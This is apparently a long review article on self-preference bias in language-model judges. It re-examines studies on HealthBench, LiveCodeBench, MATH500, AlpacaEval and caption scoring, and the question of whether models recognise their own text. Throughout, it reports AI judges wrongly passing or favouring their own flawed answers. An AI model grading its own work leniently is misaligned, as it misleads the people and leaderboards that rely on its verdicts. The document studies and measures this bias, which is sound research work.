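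HealthBench has no answer key for its 48,562 criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five large models from different families as the reference. They then calculated the same ratio of wrongly passed failures as before, where 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.54. It wrongly passed 8.3 per cent of the criteria that its own replies had failed and 5.4 per cent of those that unrelated models' replies had failed. On LiveCodeBench, where its ratio was about 20, the two rates were 38 and 1.9 per cent. Most other judges had ratios between 0.9 and 1.2 on HealthBench. Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71, so it wrongly passed its own failures less often than those of unrelated models.

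To measure the effect on a leaderboard, they subtracted the reference score from each judge's score for each model, then removed the judge's general leniency by subtracting its average difference across all twelve models. By this measure, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, overrated itself by 10.9. Five of the twelve judges underrated themselves.

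A weak judge can overrate its own replies without being biased, because a judge that can't tell good replies from bad ones will pull all scores towards the middle. Gemma 3 4B fits this pattern in part, since it marked GPT-5, the best model, down by 12.5 points. But it also seems to prefer its own family. It raised its two larger Gemma relatives by 8.5 and 5.8 points and the two Llama 4 models by less than 2, although the Llama models had lower reference scores than all three Gemma models. GPT-5 also overrated itself, which is harder to explain without bias, because pulling scores towards the middle would have lowered its own score.

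Judges were more biased toward their own replies on some criteria than on others. Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to about 212,000 verdicts to find which properties of a criterion increased this bias. The table shows the factor by which each property multiplied the odds of a wrongly lenient verdict on the judge's own reply, beyond its effect on the odds for other models' replies.

| Property of the criterion | Factor | 95 per cent interval |
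|---|---|---|
| Theme: communication | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
| Theme: emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Theme: global health | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Theme: complex responses | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Negative criterion | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

The figure for communication is striking but very uncertain. The same regression gives little evidence that the bias grows as criteria become more subjective. HealthBench also labels each criterion by the kind of quality it tests, and criteria about communication quality were no more vulnerable than criteria about accuracy. The length of a criterion made no difference either.

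### Comparing judges on the same text

If no outside reference is available, the models under test can serve as references for one another. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) did this with multimodal models, which take images as well as text, in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs. All twelve then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human captions as a guide and once without, which produced 1,296,000 scores.

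Their method, Philautia-Eval, averages the scores for each combination of judge and caption writer. It then rescales each judge's averages to the same mean and spread, so that harsh and lenient judges become comparable. Next, for each caption writer, it rescales the twelve judges' averages, which removes the effect of caption quality. A model's philautia score (from the Greek for self-love) is the resulting value for its ratings of its own captions. A score of 2 means the model rates its own captions two standard deviations above the average rating that the twelve judges give them.

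All twelve scores were positive, with and without the human captions. If judging one's own captions made no difference and the scores were independent, all twelve would be positive by chance about once in 4,000 times. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a stack of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who was not in the photograph. Most judges scored this caption below their own average, but Gemini gave it full marks.

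The size of a philautia score means less than its sign. The score measures how unusual a model's rating of itself is, so a tiny difference produces a high score if the other eleven judges agree closely. With twelve judges the maximum is a little over 3, and InternVL2.5-8B nearly reached it at 3.02. Scores can also change substantially with the choice of judges and captions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.93 when Koyama and colleagues left out one judge, LLaVA-1.5, which had rated Qwen's captions unusually low. Without the human captions, Gemini's score fell from 2.64 to 1.84 and GPT-4o's rose from 0.55 to 1.08.

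The underlying idea of holding the text fixed and varying the judge is sound, and *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens without it. Judges from four model families compared answers by other models in those families, never their own. How much more a judge supported its own family than the others mostly reflected which family wrote better answers, and correlated at 0.95 with the families' strength. By that measure, Qwen looks heavily biased, at 16.0 points, and Yi looks neutral, at −0.4. But Qwen and Yi each got 7.6 points more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges.

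### How neutral model judges are

All four methods depend on a reference, and three of them used other language models for some or all of it. A preference that all the models share is then counted as quality. Suppose a judge gives its own answers a win rate of 60 per cent, and gold judges that favour the same polished style give them 58. The DBG score is 2 percentage points, but if readers who don't favour that style would give the answers 50, the bias is 10 points. The score can also overstate the bias, if the gold judges' preferences are closer to the opponent's.

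Using several gold judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. If the three gold judges of Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues were as closely correlated, they were worth about 1.7 votes.

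Choosing judges from different companies is not a reliable remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are more accurate, and accurate models are the natural choice for a gold panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one. Shared errors are also associated with favouritism. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own. The correlation averaged 0.84, and the link remained after controlling for accuracy.

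Pombal and colleagues tested their own references for this problem. On LiveCodeBench, they examined the tests that every model's code had failed. The correct verdict was always "fail", so the judges could agree beyond chance only by making the same mistakes. Their agreement was modest, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance. On HealthBench, the researchers recalculated each judge's ratio after removing its model family from the reference panel. The ratio for gpt-oss-120B, a panel member, rose from 1.00 (no apparent bias) to 1.26. GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and the other ten ratios moved by no more than 0.02. A panel can therefore hide its own members' bias, but this check can't detect a preference that all the families share.

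There is some evidence that language models share a taste for machine-written prose. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a model judge scored stories by humans and by language models, with no indication of who had written them. People found the two groups about equally good on most of the 11 dimensions. The model judge favoured the machine-written stories throughout, and on several dimensions gave them all full marks. If a judge were compared with a panel of models that had this taste, its preference for machine prose would look like good judgment.

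### Whose taste the human reference represents

Human ratings avoid that problem but have biases of their own. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) raised the possibility that raters are more likely to believe a statement in confident or complex language. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined about 137,000 votes by users of a French site that compares chatbots, and looked for links between the votes and the answers' formatting, length and vocabulary. Longer answers also tend to have more lists and bold text, so it is hard to know which of these features readers respond to. A preference for tidy lists also may not be a bias at all.

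People also disagree, and in literary writing they disagree enough to change whether a model counts as biased. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had readers compare passages by trained writers with passages by language models, all imitating well-known authors. When the models worked from a prompt, expert readers chose the human passage 82.7 per cent of the time, while lay readers preferred the model's. In a similar experiment, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), agreement on writing quality was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among lay readers, on a scale where 0 is chance. A model that prefers its own passage to a novelist's is therefore biased by the experts' standard, even though most lay readers would agree with it.

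An experimenter can't remove this ambiguity, but can check whether a result holds under a different reference. The self-bias of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Play Favorites* held, as did the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured. They added blind human verdicts to their statistical model. The coefficient for family preference should have shrunk if the preference had been a response to better answers, but it rose from 0.370 to 0.382. The check is modest because it covered 248 comparisons on which two annotators agreed, and they agreed on only two thirds of the comparisons they saw.

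Another approach is to have models evaluate selections instead of generated text, which leaves no prose style to favour. When Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, self-preference disappeared under blind evaluation.

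## Allowing for judges' errors on hard questions

The harmful rate covers only questions that the judge itself lost, so it mixes favouritism with ordinary error on hard questions. To separate the two, Roytburg and colleagues use a control called the evaluator quality baseline. They keep the judge, the question and the opponent's better answer the same, but replace the judge's losing answer with a losing answer from another model, the proxy. The judge then has no answer of its own to favour. If it votes for the proxy's answer as often as it voted for its own, authorship made no difference.

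### How the baseline works

For each question x that the judge lost,

difference(x) = s(x, own, opponent) − s(x, proxy, opponent)

Here s is the probability that the judge votes against the opponent's answer, averaged over both answer orders. A model can serve as a proxy on a question only if its answer is also worse than the opponent's according to the reference label. If several models qualify, Roytburg and colleagues average the judge's votes for those models' answers before subtracting. The remainder is the mean difference over all the lost questions, and it is the part of the harmful rate that error on hard questions does not explain.

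A paired t-test then checks whether the remainder could be chance:

t = mean difference / √(variance of the differences / N)

where N is the number of lost questions. Questions vary a lot in difficulty, and comparing two votes on the same question removes most of that variation. The test is one-sided, so only a positive remainder can count as evidence of self-preference.

In this invented example, the judge lost four questions:

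| Question | Vote for own answer | Vote for proxy's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The experimenter would report a harmful rate of 70 per cent without the control, but the judge's self-preference is 10 percentage points once the control is applied. Four questions are too few to establish even this smaller self-preference, because the standard error is 7.4 percentage points, which gives a t of 1.36 and a p-value of about 0.13. With 40 questions and the same spread, the p-value would be well below 0.001.

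### Four earlier studies, run again

Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to 37,448 comparisons, with 16 models and nine datasets from four earlier studies. MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+ came from Chen and colleagues. AlpacaEval, German-to-English translations and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, came from Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues. Two sets of news summaries, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, came from Panickssery and colleagues. The last, QuALITY, has multiple-choice questions about long passages. Mahbub and Feng had used it to test whether disguising the wording of answers reduces self-preference.

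The table shows six of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset. Subtracting the remainder from the harmful rate gives the third column.

| Judge and dataset | Vote for own losing answer (%) | Vote for proxy's losing answer (%) | Remainder (points) | Lost examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 324 |
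| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 | 210 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 | 59 |

In the re-run, Qwen2.5-72B starts from a lower harmful rate on MATH500 than the 86.2 per cent that Chen and colleagues reported. This is probably partly because the re-run used probabilities, while they counted verdicts.

Averaging the judges within each dataset gives a broader view:

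| Dataset | Judges | Mean harmful rate (%) | Mean remainder (points) | Judges with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 11 | 39.4 | 2.0 | 2 |
| MMLU | 11 | 49.1 | 6.9 | 7 |
| MBPP+ | 11 | 32.7 | 4.4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval | 8 | 38.4 | 6.6 | 5 |
| TruthfulQA | 3 | 35.0 | 11.0 | 3 |
| Translation | 3 | 32.2 | 4.8 | 3 |
| QuALITY | 3 | 32.9 | −2.5 | 1 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 2 | 48.0 | −20.0 | 0 |
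| XSUM | 2 | 48.6 | −21.3 | 0 |

On every dataset, most of the harmful rate disappears. The choice of opponent explains a lot of it. On MATH500, when the correct answer came from Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-32B voted for its own wrong answer every time, but it also voted for the proxies' wrong answers 94 per cent of the time, so it hardly ever chose Mistral-7B's answer, whoever had written the other one. Rates this high can also hide bias, because a judge that votes for the proxies' answers 94 per cent of the time can favour itself by at most 6 percentage points.

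### What the 89.6 per cent means

Later authors have mostly repeated one number from Roytburg and colleagues' work. Chae and colleagues, for example, cite the work as attributing "roughly 90%" of measured self-preference to uncertainty in the judge. In the paper, Roytburg and colleagues write that this uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6 per cent of measured self-preference, and that only 10.4 per cent exceeds the control. In the abstract for ICML, the conference that published the work, they describe 89.6 per cent as a share of "total self-preference probability mass". In their summary for lay readers, they describe it as the share of reported instances that lack the signature of true self-preference. These are different quantities, and the last would mean that about nine in ten findings are spurious.

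For each judge and dataset, the full table of results gives the fall in the harmful rate as a percentage of the original rate. These percentages average 89.5 over the 50 rows outside the news summaries. This matches the headline figure apart from rounding, so that figure is an average of percentage reductions. Including the four rows for news summaries raises the average to 93.5.

Some reductions exceed 100 per cent because the remaining rate is negative. Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU went from 18.7 to −12.6, which enters the average as a reduction of 167 per cent and offsets judges that kept much of their bias. If each reduction were capped at 100 per cent, the average over the 50 rows would be about 85 per cent.

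A percentage reduction is also a misleading measure of bias, because even a fair judge has a harmful rate well above zero. Suppose a judge can't tell the answers apart on hard questions and votes for a proxy's answer 50 per cent of the time, but for its own answer 70 per cent of the time. The control "reduces" its harmful rate by 71 per cent, yet the remaining 20 points are a large bias. The remainder in points is easier to interpret. Over the same 50 rows, the mean harmful rate is 38.8 per cent and the mean remainder is 4.8 points.

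The other headline figure is that 51 per cent of earlier findings remain statistically significant. In the table, 28 of the 54 rows (52 per cent) have p-values below 0.05. Each row is one judge on one dataset, whereas the conference abstract refers to 51 per cent of "examples". Whether a row is significant also depends on the size of the sample as well as the size of the bias. Llama-3.1-8B's remainder of 1.0 point on MBPP+ is significant with 107 lost examples, while Qwen2.5-7B's remainder of 9.4 points on MATH500 falls just short of significance with 29.

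The text and the table differ in several places, and the table is more reliable because it matches the detailed results for each opponent. Roytburg and colleagues write that 44 per cent of experiments show no bias or negative bias, but the table has 21 such rows out of 54, or 39 per cent. For MATH500, they report five judges at or below zero, but the table has seven.

### A different ranking of judges

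The control changes which judges look biased. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B has the highest harmful rate of eight judges and Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest, 22.3 per cent. After the subtraction, Qwen2.5-32B has the second-largest remainder, 11.9 points, and Qwen2.5-0.5B has none. On code, Qwen2.5-72B moves from near the bottom of eleven judges to the top. A developer who used the harmful rate to choose which judge to retrain would have picked the wrong one in both cases.

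Larger models tend to have larger remainders. On MMLU, the remainder for Qwen2.5 rises steadily from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion, and the remainders for the four Llama judges go from −12.6 to 23.3. On code, the Llama remainders rise from −0.3 to 9.0. MATH500 is an exception, since all four Llama judges have negative remainders there.

Part of this trend may reflect larger models' greater ability to tell answers apart, since a judge must be able to do that before it can favour one of them. Qwen2.5-0.5B votes for its own losing answers 49.8 per cent of the time and for the proxies' losing answers 50.0 per cent of the time, about what random choice would produce, so the trend doesn't show that small models are fair.

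### Remainders below zero

A negative remainder means that the judge voted for its own losing answers less often than for the proxies' losing answers. Chance can explain small negative values, but 13 of the 21 rows at or below zero have a one-sided p-value above 0.975, so a two-sided test would have found a significant preference against the judge's own answers in those rows.

Some judges may mark their own work down, but a simpler explanation is that the proxies' answers were more convincing. GPT-4's proxies on news summaries were Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer than GPT-4. A proxy's summary might lose narrowly to the opponent's while GPT-4's lost badly, and the control would treat the two losses as equal. A good judge would then vote for the proxy's summary more often than for GPT-4's.

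Whichever explanation is right, the results for GPT-4 are weak evidence that it had no self-preference on summaries. They also raise a doubt about the positive remainders, because if differences in quality can lower the result by 20 points, they can also raise it, most easily for strong judges whose wrong answers are more convincing than the proxies'.

### Reasoning and uncertainty

Chen and colleagues found that judges favour their own wrong answers less when they reason step by step before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues repeated this test with the baseline and called the results inconsistent. Each cell shows the remainder in points, first without reasoning and then with it.

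| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

With reasoning, the remainder fell in 11 of the 15 cases, a more favourable result than the paper's text suggests. On MMLU it fell for all five judges. Roytburg and colleagues write that self-preference rose there, but that is true only of the uncorrected harmful rate, which rose for four of the five. On mathematics, the remainder rose for three of the five judges, including by 21 points for Qwen2.5-14B. The runs with and without reasoning also cover different samples, so some of the changes may come from the questions and not from the reasoning. For example, Llama-3.3-70B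 has 58 lost examples on MMLU without reasoning and 591 with it.

They also compared how uncertain the judges were, using the entropy of each vote. For a judge that gives an answer probability p,

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the judge is certain and 1 when it is evenly split. In 41 of 56 experiments, judges were more uncertain on questions they had lost than on those they had won, which supports the idea that lost questions are hard to judge. On the lost questions, a judge's average entropy when its own answer was present had a correlation of 0.85 with its average entropy when a proxy's answer replaced it. Roytburg and colleagues take this as a sign that favouritism does not drive the votes.

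That conclusion is too strong, because entropy ignores which answer the judge favours. A judge that gives its own losing answers a probability of 70 per cent and the proxies' losing answers 30 per cent is biased by 40 percentage points, but its entropy is 0.88 in both cases. The entropy result shows that judges are about as confident with their own answers as with others', but it doesn't show whether they are fair.

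### How far to trust the control

Some of the samples within the total of 37,448 comparisons are very small. MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+ supply 33 of the 54 rows but only 2,929 lost examples between them. Qwen2.5-72B's remainder of 20 points on MATH500 comes from 20 examples, and its p-value implies a 95 per cent interval of about 10 to 30 points. The larger AlpacaEval samples seem to include the same requests more than once, since Qwen2.5-0.5B has 1,476 lost examples against a single opponent in data with only 500 requests. Repeated examples are not independent, so the true p-values for AlpacaEval are probably larger than the published ones.

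For open-ended tasks, the control also depends on other models to judge which answers lost. Panickssery and colleagues defined the bias by comparison with human annotators. The re-run of their experiment instead used GPT-5.2 as the reference, with a prompt tuned on a small set of human judgments. GPT-5.2 comes from the same developer as the two judges, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. If it favours their style, it will count only their clearly bad summaries as losses, but it will also count some of the proxies' decent summaries as losses. That would push the remainder below zero, and all four summary results are below zero.

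Random errors in the reference have the opposite effect for strong judges. If the reference is wrong 15 per cent of the time, a judge that truly wins 80 requests in 100 will have 29 recorded losses, 12 of which are really wins. A proxy that truly wins 40 will have 57 recorded losses, 6 of which are really wins. The judge's "losing" answers are therefore better on average than the proxy's, and a fair judge would prefer them. The three gold judges for AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA and translation agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.60 to 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance, so random reference errors may explain some of the remainder on those tasks.

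Roytburg and colleagues address the objection that a proxy can lose the same question as the judge for different reasons. They reply that judges and their proxies have similar abilities overall. A judge's win rate correlates at 0.85 with the average win rate of its proxies, because a much stronger model seldom loses the same questions and so seldom serves as a proxy. Using more proxies per question also did not change the average result.

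Their second reply was to select the proxies more strictly, in two ways, on MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+. One version used only proxies that gave the same final answer as the judge. This matters because a judge that wrongly believes the answer is C will tend to vote for any text that concludes C. Its own wrong answer always matches that belief, but a proxy's often does not, and the ordinary baseline counts the difference as self-preference. The other version used only the two proxies closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table gives the average remainder in points for five of the eleven judges.

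| Judge | All proxies | Same wrong answer | Two closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8 | −3.1 | −3.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | −6.8 | −4.1 | 3.2 |

Roytburg and colleagues report that only two judges change sign, both with remainders under 5 points. In their table, four do, including Gemma-2-27B, which moves by 10 points. The table's averages also differ from the main results, where Gemma-2-27B's remainders on the three benchmarks average 3.6 points, so the table's figures are safe to compare only with each other.

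When both responses give the same wrong answer, three large judges still prefer their own by 8 to 13 points, and each result is at least three standard errors above zero. This is the study's best evidence for self-preference in the strict sense, since neither the difficulty of the question nor the judge's mistaken belief can explain it. With proxies of similar accuracy, the preference that remains is much smaller for all three judges, and only Qwen2.5-72B's is about two standard errors above zero. So part of the preference that remains after subtracting the ordinary baseline is probably there because a strong model's mistakes are more persuasive.

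### Newer models

All but one of the judges in the re-run date from 2024 or earlier. Pombal and colleagues applied a similar control to a newer judge, GPT-5, on LiveCodeBench. They compared its programs with those of one other model at a time and kept only the tests that both programs had failed. They then recalculated GPT-5's ratio of wrongly passed failures, where 1 means no self-preference.

| Other model | Tests both failed | Ratio | 95 per cent interval |
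|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 209 | 5.5 | 3.1 to 12.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 221 | 7.1 | 3.9 to 23.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 247 | 12.3 | 6.5 to 39.0 |

Subtler mistakes are an unlikely explanation, at least for the first two comparisons. About 65 per cent of GPT-5's failures were in programs that the study's twelve judges found hard to assess, compared with 68 per cent of gpt-oss-120B's and 69 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-5's self-preference on code therefore holds under a stricter control than most of the 2024 results used. On HealthBench, where the reference is a panel of models, the same comparison gave ratios of only 1.3 to 1.5.

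Experiments without such a control are harder to interpret, even when they test the newest models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. Every judge favoured its own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. In simulated consultations with patients, the advantage was 0.53 to 0.62 places.

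Comparing ranks for the same answer removes differences in answer quality, but not differences in the judges' accuracy. Suppose no judge favours itself, but four of the eight models write the best four answers and rank everything correctly, while the other four write the worst answers and rank at random. A strong model puts its own answers at 2.5 on average, while the other judges put them at 3.6, because four of those judges are guessing. A weak model puts its own answers at 4.5, while the others put them at 5.6. Every judge therefore appears to favour itself by 1.14 places, almost as much as Ansari and colleagues found.

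None of these eight models ranks medical answers at random, so this kind of error probably explains only part of their result. Factual errors could explain more of it, because a model that gets a drug interaction wrong in its answer will get it wrong again when ranking. The evaluator quality baseline would test for this by checking whether the judge also gives a high rank to another model's answer that contains the same mistake.

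### Similar models as proxies

The subtraction can also remove what many researchers would call self-preference. Suppose a judge and a proxy share a style of explanation that the judge likes. The judge votes for its own losing answers 70 per cent of the time, the proxy's 62 per cent, and equally wrong answers in an unfamiliar style 50 per cent. Subtracting the proxy's rate leaves 8 points, while a proxy with the unfamiliar style would leave 20. The 12-point difference comes from the judge's preference for familiar text, but subtracting the first proxy's rate treats it as ordinary error.

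This problem should be worst when the proxies come from the judge's own family. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, gpt-oss-120B was more lenient with GPT-5's failures on LiveCodeBench than with its own. Its ratio, measured against unrelated models, was 9.0 for GPT-5 and 6.0 for itself. If GPT-5 had been the only proxy, gpt-oss-120B would have appeared to have no self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues left out same-family proxies in their own data, the average remainder rose only from 2.0 to 2.3 points. This check does not cover unrelated models that have learned a similar style.

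Whether to count those 12 points depends on the purpose of the measurement. They give an unearned advantage to the judge and to every model that writes like it, so a developer who wants a fair leaderboard should count them. A researcher should subtract them when testing whether a model treats text differently because it wrote it, and for that question the baseline is a better measure than the harmful rate.

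## Whether models can recognize their own text

A judge can favour text for being its own only if it can somehow distinguish that text from text by others. Studies of this ability, called self-recognition, have produced conflicting results. Some found that models identify their own writing well above chance. Another found that models asked to identify their own answer pick whichever one looks best, and another found that ten recent models could hardly recognize their own text at all.

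### The conflicting results

The evidence that models can recognize their own text comes mostly from comparisons with human writing. In *Me, Myself, and AI*, Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) asked models to continue the opening of a human-written text. They later showed each model its continuation next to the person's and asked which was its own. Several larger models did this better than chance, though the small Llama 2 7B did not. Panickssery and colleagues had reported 73.5 per cent accuracy for GPT-4 on news summaries.

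*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) studied one small chat model in detail. When shown pairs of texts, the model could tell its own summaries and continuations from human ones. It could also tell them from most other models' texts, but mainly because its own were longer, and this ability largely disappeared when the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length. Relying on length is still arguably a form of self-recognition, because it uses information about how the model itself writes. The version of Llama without chat training also responded to the difference in length, but attributed the longer texts to someone else.

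A model can distinguish its own text from human writing without recognizing its own style. Chat models share many writing habits, so a model that can detect machine-written prose and identifies itself as a machine will usually choose correctly.

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could recognize their own answers, with a method based on the security questions banks ask callers. Ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, each wrote questions intended to reveal which model had answered. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose, and the researchers removed answers that named a model or a company. Each model then had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

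To compare these three versions, Davidson and colleagues assumed that a model gives every answer a score and picks the highest. The scores of other models' answers vary around 0 and those of its own answers around X, with the same spread. With two answers,

accuracy = Φ(X / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time with two answers has an X of about 0.74, and should be right about 41 per cent of the time with five. For many of the models, the results with two, three and five answers did fit a single X.

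Some models recognized their own answers well, while others did worse than chance. With answers of at most 100 words, excluding those that opened with pleasantries or a refusal, accuracy ranged from 37 per cent for Cohere's Command R+ to 67 per cent for Llama 3 70B. With no length limit, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 both mostly claimed Opus's answer as their own. Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30 per cent of the time. The overall pattern of choices stayed the same when the researchers asked which answer the models preferred instead of which they had written.

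Some models had recognizable habits. Llama 3 70B often complimented the user, and Opus often began by explaining that, as an AI, it couldn't really do what the user asked. Opus's accuracy rose from 62 per cent on plain answers to 82 per cent on answers with such a preamble. The models' own security questions were no better at revealing authorship than questions written by other models.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read all the texts, one at a time, and said whether it had written each one. Since a tenth of the texts were its own, always answering "no" would have been right 90 per cent of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82.1 per cent on the short texts and 72.3 per cent on the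 long ones.

In a second task, the models chose the author from a list of all ten. They were right 10.3 per cent of the time on one set of texts and 10.9 per cent on the other, where guessing gives 10 per cent. They attributed 94 per cent of the short texts and 97.7 per cent of the long ones to GPT and Claude models, which had written only 40 per cent of the texts. GPT-4.1 named itself every time. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves.

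### Why a low score is hard to interpret

The comparison with 90 per cent makes the models look worse than they may be. Suppose a model claims 40 of its own 100 texts and 180 of the other 900. It is right on 760 of 1,000 texts, or 76 per cent, well short of the model that always answers "no". But it claims its own texts twice as often as it claims others', so it does have some ability to recognize them. Balanced accuracy shows this, because it gives the model's own texts and the other texts equal weight:

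balanced accuracy = (share of own texts claimed + share of other texts rejected) / 2

Here it is (0.40 + 0.80) / 2, or 60 per cent, while a model that always answers "no" gets 50.

Bai and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine how often a model is right when it claims a text as its own with the share of its own texts that it claims. All the scores were below 30 per cent, which they interpret as failure. But the model in the example would score 25 per cent, and a model that claimed every text would score 18. When other models wrote nine texts in ten, a model with a low F1 score can still have a modest ability to recognize its own text.

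Naming the author of a text is a different skill from self-recognition. A model that recognized all its own texts, but guessed among the other nine authors for the rest, would be right only 20 per cent of the time. The task also requires a model to identify itself by the correct name. In its written reasoning, GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that did not exist yet, and GLM-4.5 called itself Claude in half the trials that asked for its identity. Bai and colleagues' results are good evidence that these models could not reliably identify authors, but weaker evidence that they had no ability to recognize their own text.

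### How the format changes the result

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, argue that the earlier studies disagree largely because they used different tests. In their own study, they varied the test format while keeping the models and texts the same. They tested 21 models from seven developers, 13 of them on every version of the test. The texts were answers to 250 prompts of four kinds: summaries of how-to articles, open-ended conversation, questions on harmful or sensitive subjects, and programming problems.

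The researchers showed a model either two answers, one of them its own, or a single answer that had a 50% chance of being its own. The answers appeared either in the user's message, as in most earlier studies, or in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given them. In the second case, the user then said that another model's text might have replaced the original. The researchers swapped the order of paired answers and used balanced accuracy to score judgments of single answers.

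Accuracy was typically higher with pairs than with single answers, and higher with text in the user's turn than in the assistant's. It also varied more between models. With pairs in the user's turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 reached about 80 per cent or more on all four kinds of task, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite fell significantly below 50 per cent on several. With single answers, most models were close to 50 per cent. The effect of the kind of task also differed between models. With single answers, gpt-oss-120B did much better on sensitive questions, apparently because it refused most of them and its refusals were easy to recognize.

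These differences help explain why a test with pairs might find strong recognition while a test like that of Bai and colleagues finds almost none. They don't fully explain the conflict, because St. Amand and colleagues compared models only with other models. Laine and colleagues may have found some of their success because it is easier to distinguish a model's text from human writing.

### The quality heuristic

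Several models scored far below 50 per cent. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent, so these models must have been using a misleading cue. St. Amand and colleagues call this the quality heuristic, meaning that the model identifies whichever text seems better as its own.

Suppose a model has no self-recognition and claims every text that it finds good. It finds 70 per cent of its own answers good, along with 40 per cent of a weak rival's, 70 per cent of an equal rival's and 90 per cent of a strong rival's. With one answer at a time, its results in per cent are:

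| Rival | Own answers claimed | Rival's answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Equal | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Strong | 70 | 10 | 40 |

The model follows the same rule in every row. It appears to recognize its own text against the weak rival only because it rejects many bad answers, and it scores below chance against the strong rival because it claims nearly all the good answers as its own. With pairs, it would get the same scores if it guessed at random whenever both answers were good or both were bad. But a model can often tell which of two good answers is better, so scores with pairs should be further from 50, as they were in the experiment.

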